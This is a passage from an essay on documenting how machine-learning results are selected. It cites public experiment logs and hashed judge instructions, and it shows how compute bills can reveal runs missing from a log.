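Some projects already do parts of this. Marin documents its experiments in public as they happen, including the mistakes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes a table tracing each reported number to the procedure that selected it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) discloses in a footnote that an earlier pilot had used the scenarios of one evaluation. No selection relied on the pilot, but the paper still acknowledges that the evaluation "is not virgin". The Agaram team wrote the judge's instructions and computed a digital fingerprint of them before any of the replies in its final comparison existed, so that any later change to the instructions could be detected.

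No log will record everything that went into a choice. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much past experience has narrowed the settings that people try on a popular model. This is part of a wider problem, which is that logs leave out what designers already know.

A log can also be incomplete, by accident or on purpose, but the computing bill gives an independent check on it. Suppose the log lists 16 runs of 1,000 GPU-hours each, and the bill is for 20,000 GPU-hours. The missing 4,000 hours could be four more full runs, which would raise the count from 4 bits to 4.3, or 40 runs stopped a tenth of the way through, which would raise it to 5.8.
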